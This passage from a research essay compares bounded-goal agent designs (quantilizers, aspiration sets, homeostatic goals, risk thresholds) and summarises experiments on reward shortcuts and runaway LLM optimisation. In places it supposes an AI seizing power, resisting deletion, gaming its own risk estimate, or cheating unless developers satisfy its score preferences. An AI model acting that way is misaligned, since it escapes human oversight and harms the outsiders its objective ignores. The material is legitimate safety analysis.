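A 0.1-quantilizer causes at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The designers don't have to know what the harm is, which is the main attraction of the design.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 parents would seize control of the street to protect a child, costing the neighbours £1 million, and the other parents would cost them nothing. The average loss is £100 per parent. An agent that maximises only the child's safety will always seize the street if that is the safest option.

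| Agent | Chance of seizing the street | Neighbours' expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random parent | 1 in 10,000 | £100 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1 in 1,000 | £1,000 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 1 in 100 | £10,000 |
| 0.001-quantilizer | 1 in 10 | £100,000 |
| Maximiser | certain | £1,000,000 |

A quantilizer always stops somewhere, because it only does things that somebody in the base distribution might do. But q limits how far the agent departs from ordinary behaviour, not the child's risk. If only 1 parent in 1,000 would get the risk below 1 in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer does so 1% of the time. To be sure of getting the risk that low, the designers have to set q at 0.001 and accept a 1 in 10 chance that the agent seizes the street.

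The bound also depends on how people already behave. If ordinary parents impose heavy burdens on their neighbours, the quantilizer may impose ten times as much. And the bound weakens over a series of decisions. If a plan has ten steps, each of which 1 parent in 10 would take, a 0.1-quantilizer could take them all and so do something that only 1 parent in 10 billion would have done. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm that finds the right policy with a manageable amount of computing.

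Carey examined when the guarantee holds. Call the part of the designers' wishes that they left out of the utility function I, and suppose that it can only lower the true value of an action. If people in the base distribution lose at most k on average through I, then

E_Q[U + I] ≥ E_Q[U] − k ÷ q

No other strategy offers a better guarantee under these conditions. The conditions fit the guardian example, because the neighbours' losses are the kind of thing that a safety score leaves out. If the omitted part can instead raise an action's value but lower it only by a limited amount, pure imitation or pure maximisation has the better guarantee. In Carey's three simulated tasks, quantilizers did better than agents that maximised a flawed score, but in two of the three they did somewhat worse than imitators.

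A satisficer might delegate its work to a maximiser, but a quantilizer will rarely do so if people in the base distribution rarely would. It is unclear whether anyone could write down a suitable base distribution for a capable agent, and LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something engineers could build.

### Aspiration-based agents

Some researchers would rather avoid utility functions. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe an agent that keeps track of several quantities without trying to make any of them as large as possible. Its instruction is an "aspiration set", a range of acceptable totals. In their example, the agent should buy ten oranges or apples for at most €1 each. If o, a and c are the oranges, the apples and the total price, the set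 is

{(o, a, c) : o, a ≥ 0; c ≤ o + a = 10}

The agent succeeds if the expected totals at the end of its run fall within the target set. To work out which expected totals it can still achieve from each situation, it needs a complete model of its environment, including the probability of every result of every action. It gives each candidate action its own target, so that these targets average out to something inside the original set, and then chooses an action, possibly at random. Once it sees the result, it shifts the target for the remaining steps, and shrinks it if necessary, so that it stays achievable. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent will meet any target that was achievable at the start.

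The guardian's aspiration could be at most 0.000001 expected deaths a year and an expected loss to neighbours of at most £900. Ten measures meet it if the neighbours pay 90% of the cost. The agent may add an eleventh measure if the aspiration still allows it, but it has no reason to. As with a satisficer, many plans usually qualify. The researchers treat this as an advantage because the agent can use separate safety criteria to pick the more cautious plan.

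This is the only design so far that gives a limit on outsiders' losses the same standing as the limit on the child's risk. But both limits apply to averages, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing the neighbours £900,000 counts the same as a certain loss of £900. The designers could track large losses as a separate quantity, but only if they anticipated the problem.

### Homeostatic goals

Bodies keep temperature, water and salt within a healthy range. In Pihlakas's *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, artificial agents would have goals of this kind. Each has a set point, and the agent loses utility whenever it is above or below it. One simple formula is

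U = −Σᵢ wᵢ × (xᵢ − sᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the current level of quantity i, sᵢ is its set point and wᵢ is its weight. Squaring makes one large deviation worse than several small ones, so the agent turns to whichever need is furthest from its set point. Eating twice as much doesn't make up for having nothing to drink. When every quantity is close to its set point, the agent can rest.

Pihlakas argues that such agents would also be easier to correct. They expect their set points to change, so they have less reason to plan far ahead or resist new instructions.

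The comparison with the body doesn't hold for safety. A body temperature of 41°C is dangerous and so is one of 33°C, but a child's risk of death can never be too low. If the set point is zero, the risk can only deviate from it by being higher. The penalty keeps shrinking as the agent adds measures, but the risk never reaches zero.

Designers could instead set the target risk at 1 in a million and penalise deviations on both sides. The agent would then stop after ten measures. But if the council built a pedestrian crossing that cut the remaining risk to a tenth, the child would be "too safe", and the agent could improve its score by removing three of the locks. An aspiration set that has a lower limit on risk would lead to the same absurd result.

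People who say there is too much safety mean there is too much of something else, such as expense, confinement or trouble for the neighbours. The formula can include each of these as a separate quantity. In the table, risk is measured in deaths per million and cost in pounds a year. Both have a set point of zero and a weight of 1.

| Measures | Penalty for risk | Penalty for cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
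| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 250,000 | 10,000 | 260,000 |
| 2 | 62,500 | 40,000 | 102,500 |
| 3 | 15,625 | 90,000 | 105,625 |
| 4 | 3,906 | 160,000 | 163,906 |

The agent stops after two measures, well short of 1 in a million, because the designers gave cost a weight. With a smaller weight, it would go further. This method differs from the guardian's original one only in its curve.

Pihlakas warns that an agent with an excessively strong safety goal might devote the whole universe's resources to verifying that it is completely safe, and that building guarantees against future risks may be an unbounded goal. Pihlakas suggests giving safety diminishing returns, but this works only if the agent's other goals carry enough weight, as they did for the guardian.

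### When the limit is out of reach

So far, the agent has known the child's risk exactly. Suppose instead there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that its model of the world omits something that will kill the child, such as a poisonous fume that none of its measures would stop. After ten measures, the child's total risk is about 1 in 91,000. After twenty, it is almost exactly 1 in 100,000, and no further measure will lower it noticeably. The limit of 1 in a million is a tenth of the lowest risk the agent can achieve.

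| Design | Measures if the model is sound | Measures if it may hide the error |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on outcomes | no end | no end |
| Satisficer told to continue until it reaches the limit | ten | no end |
| Chance constraint, with savings as the other goal | ten | no plan qualifies |
| 0.1-quantilizer | depends on the random draw | same as before |
| Aspiration of at most 1 in a million | at least ten | no plan qualifies |
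| Homeostatic, with risk at a set point of 1 in a million | ten | no end |
| Homeostatic, with risk and cost at zero | two | two |
| Weighing costs, with the child's life at £2 million | four | four |

An agent told to continue until the risk is below 1 in a million never stops if it cannot reduce the risk that far. The threshold was supposed to cap the goal, but the agent behaves as if it had no cap until the threshold is met. If its measures burden other people, those burdens grow without limit while the child gains almost nothing. Chance constraints and aspirations fail differently. They permit no plan at all, so the designers have to specify what the agent should do instead.

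The agent might try to remove the hidden error by testing its model. Good tests help, but they also rest on assumptions that could be wrong. The agent can't confirm so low a risk directly by observing one family, because that would take millions of years, as it would for a power plant.

A stricter limit is more likely to be out of reach, so tightening it for safety may turn an agent that stops into one that doesn't. Designers could avoid this by also having the agent stop when the next measure would reduce the risk by less than, say, 1 in 10 million. The agent then stops after 13 measures whether or not it has reached the limit. But if someone divides one large precaution into many small ones, each may fall below the cut-off, which is the adding-up problem again.

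Pihlakas discusses a similar difficulty, in which a goal that the agent can't achieve always remains the furthest from its set point, so the agent gives it all its attention. Pihlakas proposes triage, which means abandoning some goals. But nobody would want the agent to give up on a child's safety altogether. It would have to keep taking only the precautions whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks. The designers would then need to say how much a reduction in risk is worth, which the threshold had seemed to make unnecessary.

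### Thresholds on the agent's own estimate

None of these agents can observe the child's true risk, so each compares the threshold with its own estimate. That estimate can fall below 1 in a million while the child is still in danger.

Errors in estimating risk matter more when the agent chooses among many plans. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans, each with a true risk of 1 in 100,000, and underestimates the risk of 1% of them by a factor of ten or more. About ten plans will then appear to meet the limit, and the agent will choose one of them even though none actually meets it. The more plans the agent searches, the more will wrongly appear to meet the limit.

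The general tendency, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that some gap between what developers intend and what a trained system pursues is unavoidable, because developers can't write down their intentions perfectly, training data is finite, and training never finds the ideal solution. The gap may do little harm under weak optimisation, but strong optimisation can turn the system's behaviour against what the developers intended. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation it takes for this to happen.

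The error that always remains won't necessarily be disastrous, and Maier and colleagues claim only that the worst case is plausibly the normal one. But even this weaker claim is a problem for a limit of 1 in a million, since very small errors matter at that level. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation itself. A quantilizer does something like this by restricting how far the agent may go in search of a high score, whereas a probability threshold lets the agent search without limit for a plan that passes.

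An agent may also have a reason to avoid information. In a reply on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong considered a satisficer that must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold in future. He thought it would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, because its estimate could not fall if it received no more information.

For example, suppose the agent puts the child's risk at 0.98 in a million and could test the smoke alarm for free. There is a 95% chance that the alarm works, which would lower the estimate to 0.93, and a 5% chance that it is faulty, which would raise it to 1.93. The average is still 0.98, so an honest agent can't expect the test to raise or lower its estimate on average. But if the agent is told to keep the estimate below 1, the test can't help, because the estimate is already low enough, and it has a 5% chance of pushing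 the estimate over the limit. A parent would still run the test, because they could replace a faulty alarm.

Designers can reduce these problems by having a separate checker estimate the risk, as regulators do for nuclear plants. The estimate is then independent of the agent's search, although the agent may still learn which plans the checker tends to approve by mistake.

### Outsiders need a term of their own

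Soares attributed the broom's flood partly to Mickey's scoring, which gave no value to a dry floor. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often push the others to extreme values. For a protective agent, the neighbours' losses are one of the variables the objective omits. A threshold on the child's risk limits how much protection the agent seeks, but still gives those losses no weight.

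Suppose the agent can reach 1 in a million either with the ten measures, which cost the family £1,000, or by closing the street, which costs the family nothing and the neighbours £5,000. A chance-constrained agent whose other goal is the family's savings will close the street. To prevent this, the designers can have it choose the plan with the lowest value of

C_family + w × C_outsiders

among those that meet the limit, where w is the weight of outsiders' losses from the guardian's rule. The agent leaves the street open if w × £5,000 is more than £1,000, so any weight above 0.2 is enough. This protects the neighbours where a cheaper plan exists. If closing the street is the only way to reach the limit, the agent closes it whatever the weight.

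A separate cap on outsiders' losses would prevent even that, but then the two limits can conflict. If the neighbours may lose at most £900 and no plan within that cap gets the child's risk down to 1 in a million, the designers have to decide which limit to relax. Always relaxing the cap on losses gives the child lexical priority again, while relaxing the limit on the child's risk means the threshold is no longer a guarantee. The designers could also let the agent trade the child's risk against outsiders' losses at a finite rate, but that rate would decide every other case as well, making the thresholds largely unnecessary.

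As with any probability threshold, the agent also has to count risks to outsiders over the same period as risks to the child.

### Preferences that an overseer can satisfy

In 2026, AI safety researchers also discussed agents with unintended preferences that developers could satisfy with few resources. For example, training might give an AI system a desire for high scores. Developers could give it a high score on every task as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. It would then have little reason to cheat.

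This works because the developers control the thing the system wants and can supply all of it. They can't do that for a protective goal. They can pay for locks and guards, for example, but can't guarantee that the child will live. A small change in wording can turn a goal they can satisfy into a protective one. If a system wants its developers to keep a copy of it, they can satisfy that preference by making the copy. If it wants never to be deleted, it has a protective goal, since a fire could destroy that copy and any others they make.

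A protective agent near its limit may still be cautious about gambles. Suppose ten measures are in place and the agent could eliminate the child's remaining risk by seizing power. If it tried and failed, its overseers would shut it down and the risk would return to 1 in 1,000. Even an agent that cares only about the child should try only if its chance of success is above 99.9%. The same threshold applies to a system that would score 0.999 by cooperating, 1 by succeeding and 0 by failing.

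The two differ when there is no danger of failure. If the overseers give the second system a full score of 1, even certain success would add nothing, but the protective agent would still gain by closing one more street that nobody can defend. Overseers could easily satisfy an agent that cared only about its own estimate of the risk by showing it a lower number, but that agent would not be protecting the child.

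## Experiments on artificial agents with bounded goals

An agent that has to keep its own estimate of a risk below some limit can do so by lowering the estimate without reducing the danger. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave simulated agents needs that worked somewhat like hunger, and gave some of the agents a similar shortcut by letting them set those needs to zero at any time. Metoyer wanted to know whether limiting the total reward for satisfying the needs would keep the agents from neglecting their main task.

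### A reward capped at 0.75

The agents learned through trial and error guided by a numerical reward, a method called reinforcement learning. In the first task, DoorKey, an agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earns up to 1 point for reaching the goal, and slightly less the longer it takes.

It also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and grows steadily until the agent does something to relieve it. Metoyer added up the squares of the three levels to get the agent's "drive", D, and rewarded the agent at each step for any fall in D. Over a run of T steps, these rewards add up to

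(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

because the terms in between cancel out. D starts at 0.75 and can't be negative, so no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 in total from the needs.

The shortcut was an extra action, like a button, that set all three needs to zero. The first press takes D from 0.75 to 0 and earns 0.75. If the needs then grow for 40 steps at a rate of 1/160 per step, each reaches 0.25 and D rises to 0.1875, so the agent loses 0.1875 and another press only earns that back.

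The agent learned to solve DoorKey in 71 of 80 training runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it. In KeyCorridor, a similar task in which the agent has to fetch a ball from behind a locked door, it succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without the button and in none of 20 with it.

### Why the cap did not prevent the failure

The cap limits how much an agent can gain by ignoring the task. An agent that never reaches the goal gets at most 0.75, while one that presses the button and then walks to the goal collects both rewards. In all 200 layouts of each task that Metoyer checked, the best route to the goal with the button available was worth at least 1.46, counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. The agents that failed DoorKey earned about 0.7.

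An agent that maximised its reward would therefore press the button once or twice and still solve the task. Metoyer describes the result as a failure of the learner because the objective's optimum was fine but the learning algorithm didn't find it.

The agents acted almost at random. Depending on the setting, they got the key in 73–92% of episodes but got through the door in at most 17%, and most episodes ran nearly to the time limit. They didn't become fixated on the button. When needs grew slowly, they pressed it on 6–10% of steps, below the 14% expected from choosing among their seven actions at random.

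Metoyer suggests that a random agent presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low and earns it most of the 0.75 before it has learned anything. The frequent small rewards from pressing may then mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer did not test this explanation.

Penalizing the agent for pressing the button solved the problem. The table covers DoorKey with slowly growing needs, in one of the two training settings Metoyer tried.

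| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |
| No button | 20 of 20 | not applicable |

In a simplified version of the task, an ideal agent stops pressing the button once the penalty per press exceeds 0.0114. The trained agents kept pressing at a penalty of 0.01 and had nearly stopped at 0.1, though at 0.1 they learned more slowly than agents without a button. Metoyer had expected only 3 of the 20 runs to succeed at 0.1.

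Agents with no needs solved the task in 11 of 20 runs in the same setting. The needs therefore helped agents that had to act to relieve them, and harmed agents that got relief without acting.

Some agents without a button also got stuck. They kept dropping the key and picking it up again, which relieved one need while the other two stayed close to their maximum. This reduced their total reward. Agents got stuck this way in 18 of 20 DoorKey runs when needs grew quickly and in none when needs grew slowly. The behavior never lasted in KeyCorridor.

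Metoyer recorded predictions before each main round of experiments, and the results did not support 9 of the 23 hypotheses. One unsupported hypothesis was that agents start juggling the key because they haven't yet found the goal. When Metoyer started some agents in the goal room early in training, 10 of 20 still juggled the key, compared with 9 of 20 without this change. Results in both environments supported the prediction that the button would displace the task, and having predicted this result makes it more credible than one noticed afterwards. But the calculation that solving the task always yields more reward came after the experiments, and nobody outside the project verified when Metoyer recorded the predictions.

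The largest gap is that Metoyer used one learning algorithm with almost the same settings throughout. One setting controls how strongly training encourages random behaviour. Since the failed agents behaved almost randomly, a different value might have changed the result.

The agents' goal was quite different from a protective one. They had no danger to guard against and no one to protect, and the 0.75 limit applied to reward rather than risk. The experiment is more informative about the signal that makes a protector stop. In people, a feeling of knowing usually ends a round of checking, and they normally have to take a precaution to get it. Metoyer's agents could get the equivalent signal without any such action.

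### Too little and too much food

Homeostatic goals are meant to keep an agent within a healthy range, so that it has no reason to go to extremes. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, built small simulated worlds to test whether agents could learn such goals. In one, the agent loses points if its body has too little or too much food. In others, it collects as much food as possible, or collects food among predators that move at random.

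Pihlakas trained agents with three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C. Each algorithm had 100 trials of about a million training steps, and each trial ended with 100 test episodes of 400 steps. The language model GPT-4o-mini had one trial, with 400 steps of practice and 400 of testing. The table gives average scores when the layout changed between episodes, with ranges across three versions of each algorithm.

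| Agent | Collect food without limit | Keep food in a healthy range | Collect food among predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.85 | −90.75 | −3.81 |
| DQN | 19.86 to 19.88 | −91.56 to −90.68 | 19.00 to 19.16 |
| PPO | 4.47 to 9.46 | −92.35 to −92.28 | −46.44 to −22.12 |
| A2C | 0.50 to 0.62 | −92.33 to −92.29 | −49.22 to −13.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −67.25 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 18.19 |

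The DQN results are the most informative. These agents collected food about as well as the hand-written rules but did no better than chance at keeping it in a healthy range. PPO and A2C did poorly even at collecting food, so their failure to keep it in the healthy range may have little to do with having to stop. The task is possible, since the hand-written rules managed it.

When the layout stayed the same, the best DQN version improved to −72.91, which is still very poor. The averages combine the penalties for too little and too much, so an agent with a score of −90 may have starved or overeaten. Averages can also hide rare failures. Pihlakas sometimes saw DQN agents do notably well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other 5%.

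The predator world is closer to protection because the agent has to keep itself from harm. But no level of safety counts as enough, since the agent loses points for every injury. The food world does have a level that counts as enough, but that threshold applies to an outcome the agent can sense directly. Neither world sets a level of remaining risk at which the agent should stop.

In one of the other worlds, two agents share a single food tile. Only one can eat at a time, and each earns points for letting the other eat. With changing layouts, the trained agents averaged between −90 and −82, GPT-4o-mini scored 11.35 in its only trial, and the hand-written rules scored 41.50. Because the agents earned points for sharing, the result doesn't show how they would treat an outsider whose losses didn't affect their score.

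### Language models with a target to hold

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) gives language models only numbers, without a map. At each step, the model sees how far a quantity is from its target and chooses how much to consume, while random changes push the quantity up or down. The model receives a reward that falls if the quantity moves too far from the target in either direction. Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with ten trials of 100 steps for each task.

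Both models largely succeeded at holding a single quantity at its target. With two independent quantities, they often did well at first and then began consuming more and more of one. In one trial, GPT-4o mini increased its consumption of the second quantity by about five units at a time. At step 99 it consumed 325 units, and the quantity was 10,984 above its target. The random changes shown for that trial never exceeded seven units. The model still kept the other quantity within about six units of its target, so it hadn't simply lost track of the task.

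In another trial, one of the less dramatic failures, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps, then let the second drift to more than 220 above its target.

In a separate task with no upper targets, the model had to divide a limited amount of consumption between two goals, each with diminishing returns. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a balanced split but by step 11 was putting all ten units into the first goal. It was still doing so at step 100, when the totals were 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint to balance the goals helped considerably but didn't prevent every failure.

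Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report overall failure rates, and they selected the trials in their tables to illustrate failures. Some trials went well to the end. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an earlier account of the work by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that models sometimes stopped correcting for the random changes to a quantity, and that once a model had gone wrong it usually didn't recover.

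The models' context windows, which limit how much text they can take in at once, were far from full, so running out of room doesn't explain the failures. The researchers suggest that a model may copy the pattern of its own recent answers, or fall back on maximising when it is confused. The steady increase of five units at a time looks like a copied pattern, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

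Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so newer ones may well do better. The tests also gave the model its exact distance from the target, whereas a model protecting a child would have evidence only that the child is alive, which is compatible with a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Still, the results suggest that specifying what counts as enough doesn't guarantee that a model will stop there, particularly when it has something else to attend to.

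### Budgets for harm

Constrained reinforcement learning comes closer to a limit on risk. Designers give the agent a reward to maximise and a separate limit on harm, such as the number of steps in which a robot may exceed a set speed. In the usual version, the average harm per episode must stay within this limit. A chance constraint instead limits the probability of harm.

A common training method puts a price on harm and adjusts it as the agent learns. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times the harm, where λ is the price. After each update,

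λ ← λ + α × (g − ε)

where g is the measured harm, ε is the budget and α sets how fast the price moves. The price cannot fall below zero. If both ε and α are 0.01 and the measured harm is 0.11, the price rises by 0.001. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the price can swing back and forth, and that the agent will violate the constraint if the price reacts too slowly.

In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, agents with no limit on harm earned high rewards but caused too much harm. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that agents trained with an adjustable penalty for harm stayed within their limits more consistently than agents trained with another method, CPO. Limits on harm can therefore work, but an agent that stays within its limit on average can still cause great harm in some episodes.

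*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example in which the budget allows an average of 25 units of harm per episode. An agent that causes no harm in 90 episodes and 100 units in each of the other ten averages 10, well within the budget, although each of those ten episodes causes four times the permitted average. When the agent is a neural network, the adjustable penalty doesn't guarantee that even the average will stay within the budget.

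Counting how often an agent goes over budget is more informative, but it doesn't show by how much. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured both for agents that adapt to a task from a record of their earlier attempts, without further training. In one speed-limit task, the proposed method, Safe AD, exceeded its budget in 35.6% of episodes and a rival in 36.4%. The average excess across all episodes was 2.2 units for Safe AD and 40.5 for the rival, or about 6 and 111 when counting only the episodes that went over budget.

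An agent can also stay within its budget because it performs its task poorly. When the task was to find a goal in a dark room, the method that exceeded its budget least often (in 10.8% of episodes) didn't find the goal.

In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents had to decide how long to wait before adjusting a machine. With an adjustable penalty and a budget of 0.01, the violation rate was 7.95% for a pendulum and 35.40% for a four-rotor drone. By the end of training, these rates had risen to 43.49% and 59.35%. The pendulum's final rates varied so much between training runs that some runs must have violated the limit most of the time and others hardly at all.

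The same study tested a hard override, which replaces the agent's action whenever a check predicts a violation. Violations fell to zero, as the design guarantees. For a protective agent, the check would have to predict reliably which actions raise the risk above the limit, and a limit of 1 in a million leaves little room for error.

Stopping an agent from outside doesn't teach it to stop. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) makes this point about agents with a limit on the resources they may use. If training always cuts the agent off at the limit, it never experiences what happens beyond it, so its perfect record in training isn't evidence that it would stop without the cut-off. One of the paper's objectives limits the probability of exceeding the budget. This has the same form as a "safe enough" threshold on the probability of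 harm, but it applies to resource use.

These results don't settle how often agents use their whole harm budget, because neither an average nor a count of violations shows how much of the budget an agent used when it stayed within it. The rule for adjusting the penalty does give agents a reason to use all of it. The penalty falls whenever harm is below the budget, and once it reaches zero, the agent ignores harm until the penalty rises again. A penalty that applies from the first unit of harm would keep up the pressure to reduce it, as a finite value for the child's life did for the guardian.

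The budgets also limit harm that the agent causes while pursuing another goal. A guardian's agent would have to reduce a danger that already exists, and might burden outsiders to do it. An agent can often stay within a harm budget by doing less, but if a guardian does less, the child's risk stays at 1 in 1,000.

### Testing a risk threshold directly

None of these experiments gave an agent someone to protect and a level of residual risk at which to stop. A simulation of the guardian example, with neighbours bearing 90% of the cost, could test this directly. The experimenters would set the threshold at 1 in a million and record whether the agent stops after ten measures, carries on, or looks for a way to change its estimate of the risk. They could then repeat the test with the risk hidden, so the agent has to estimate it.

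To check the result, the experimenters could build the true risk into the simulation and calculate it from the measures the agent chooses. Counting simulated deaths would work poorly, because confirming a risk of 1 in a million would take millions of simulated years, just as confirming it at a power plant would take millions of years of operation.
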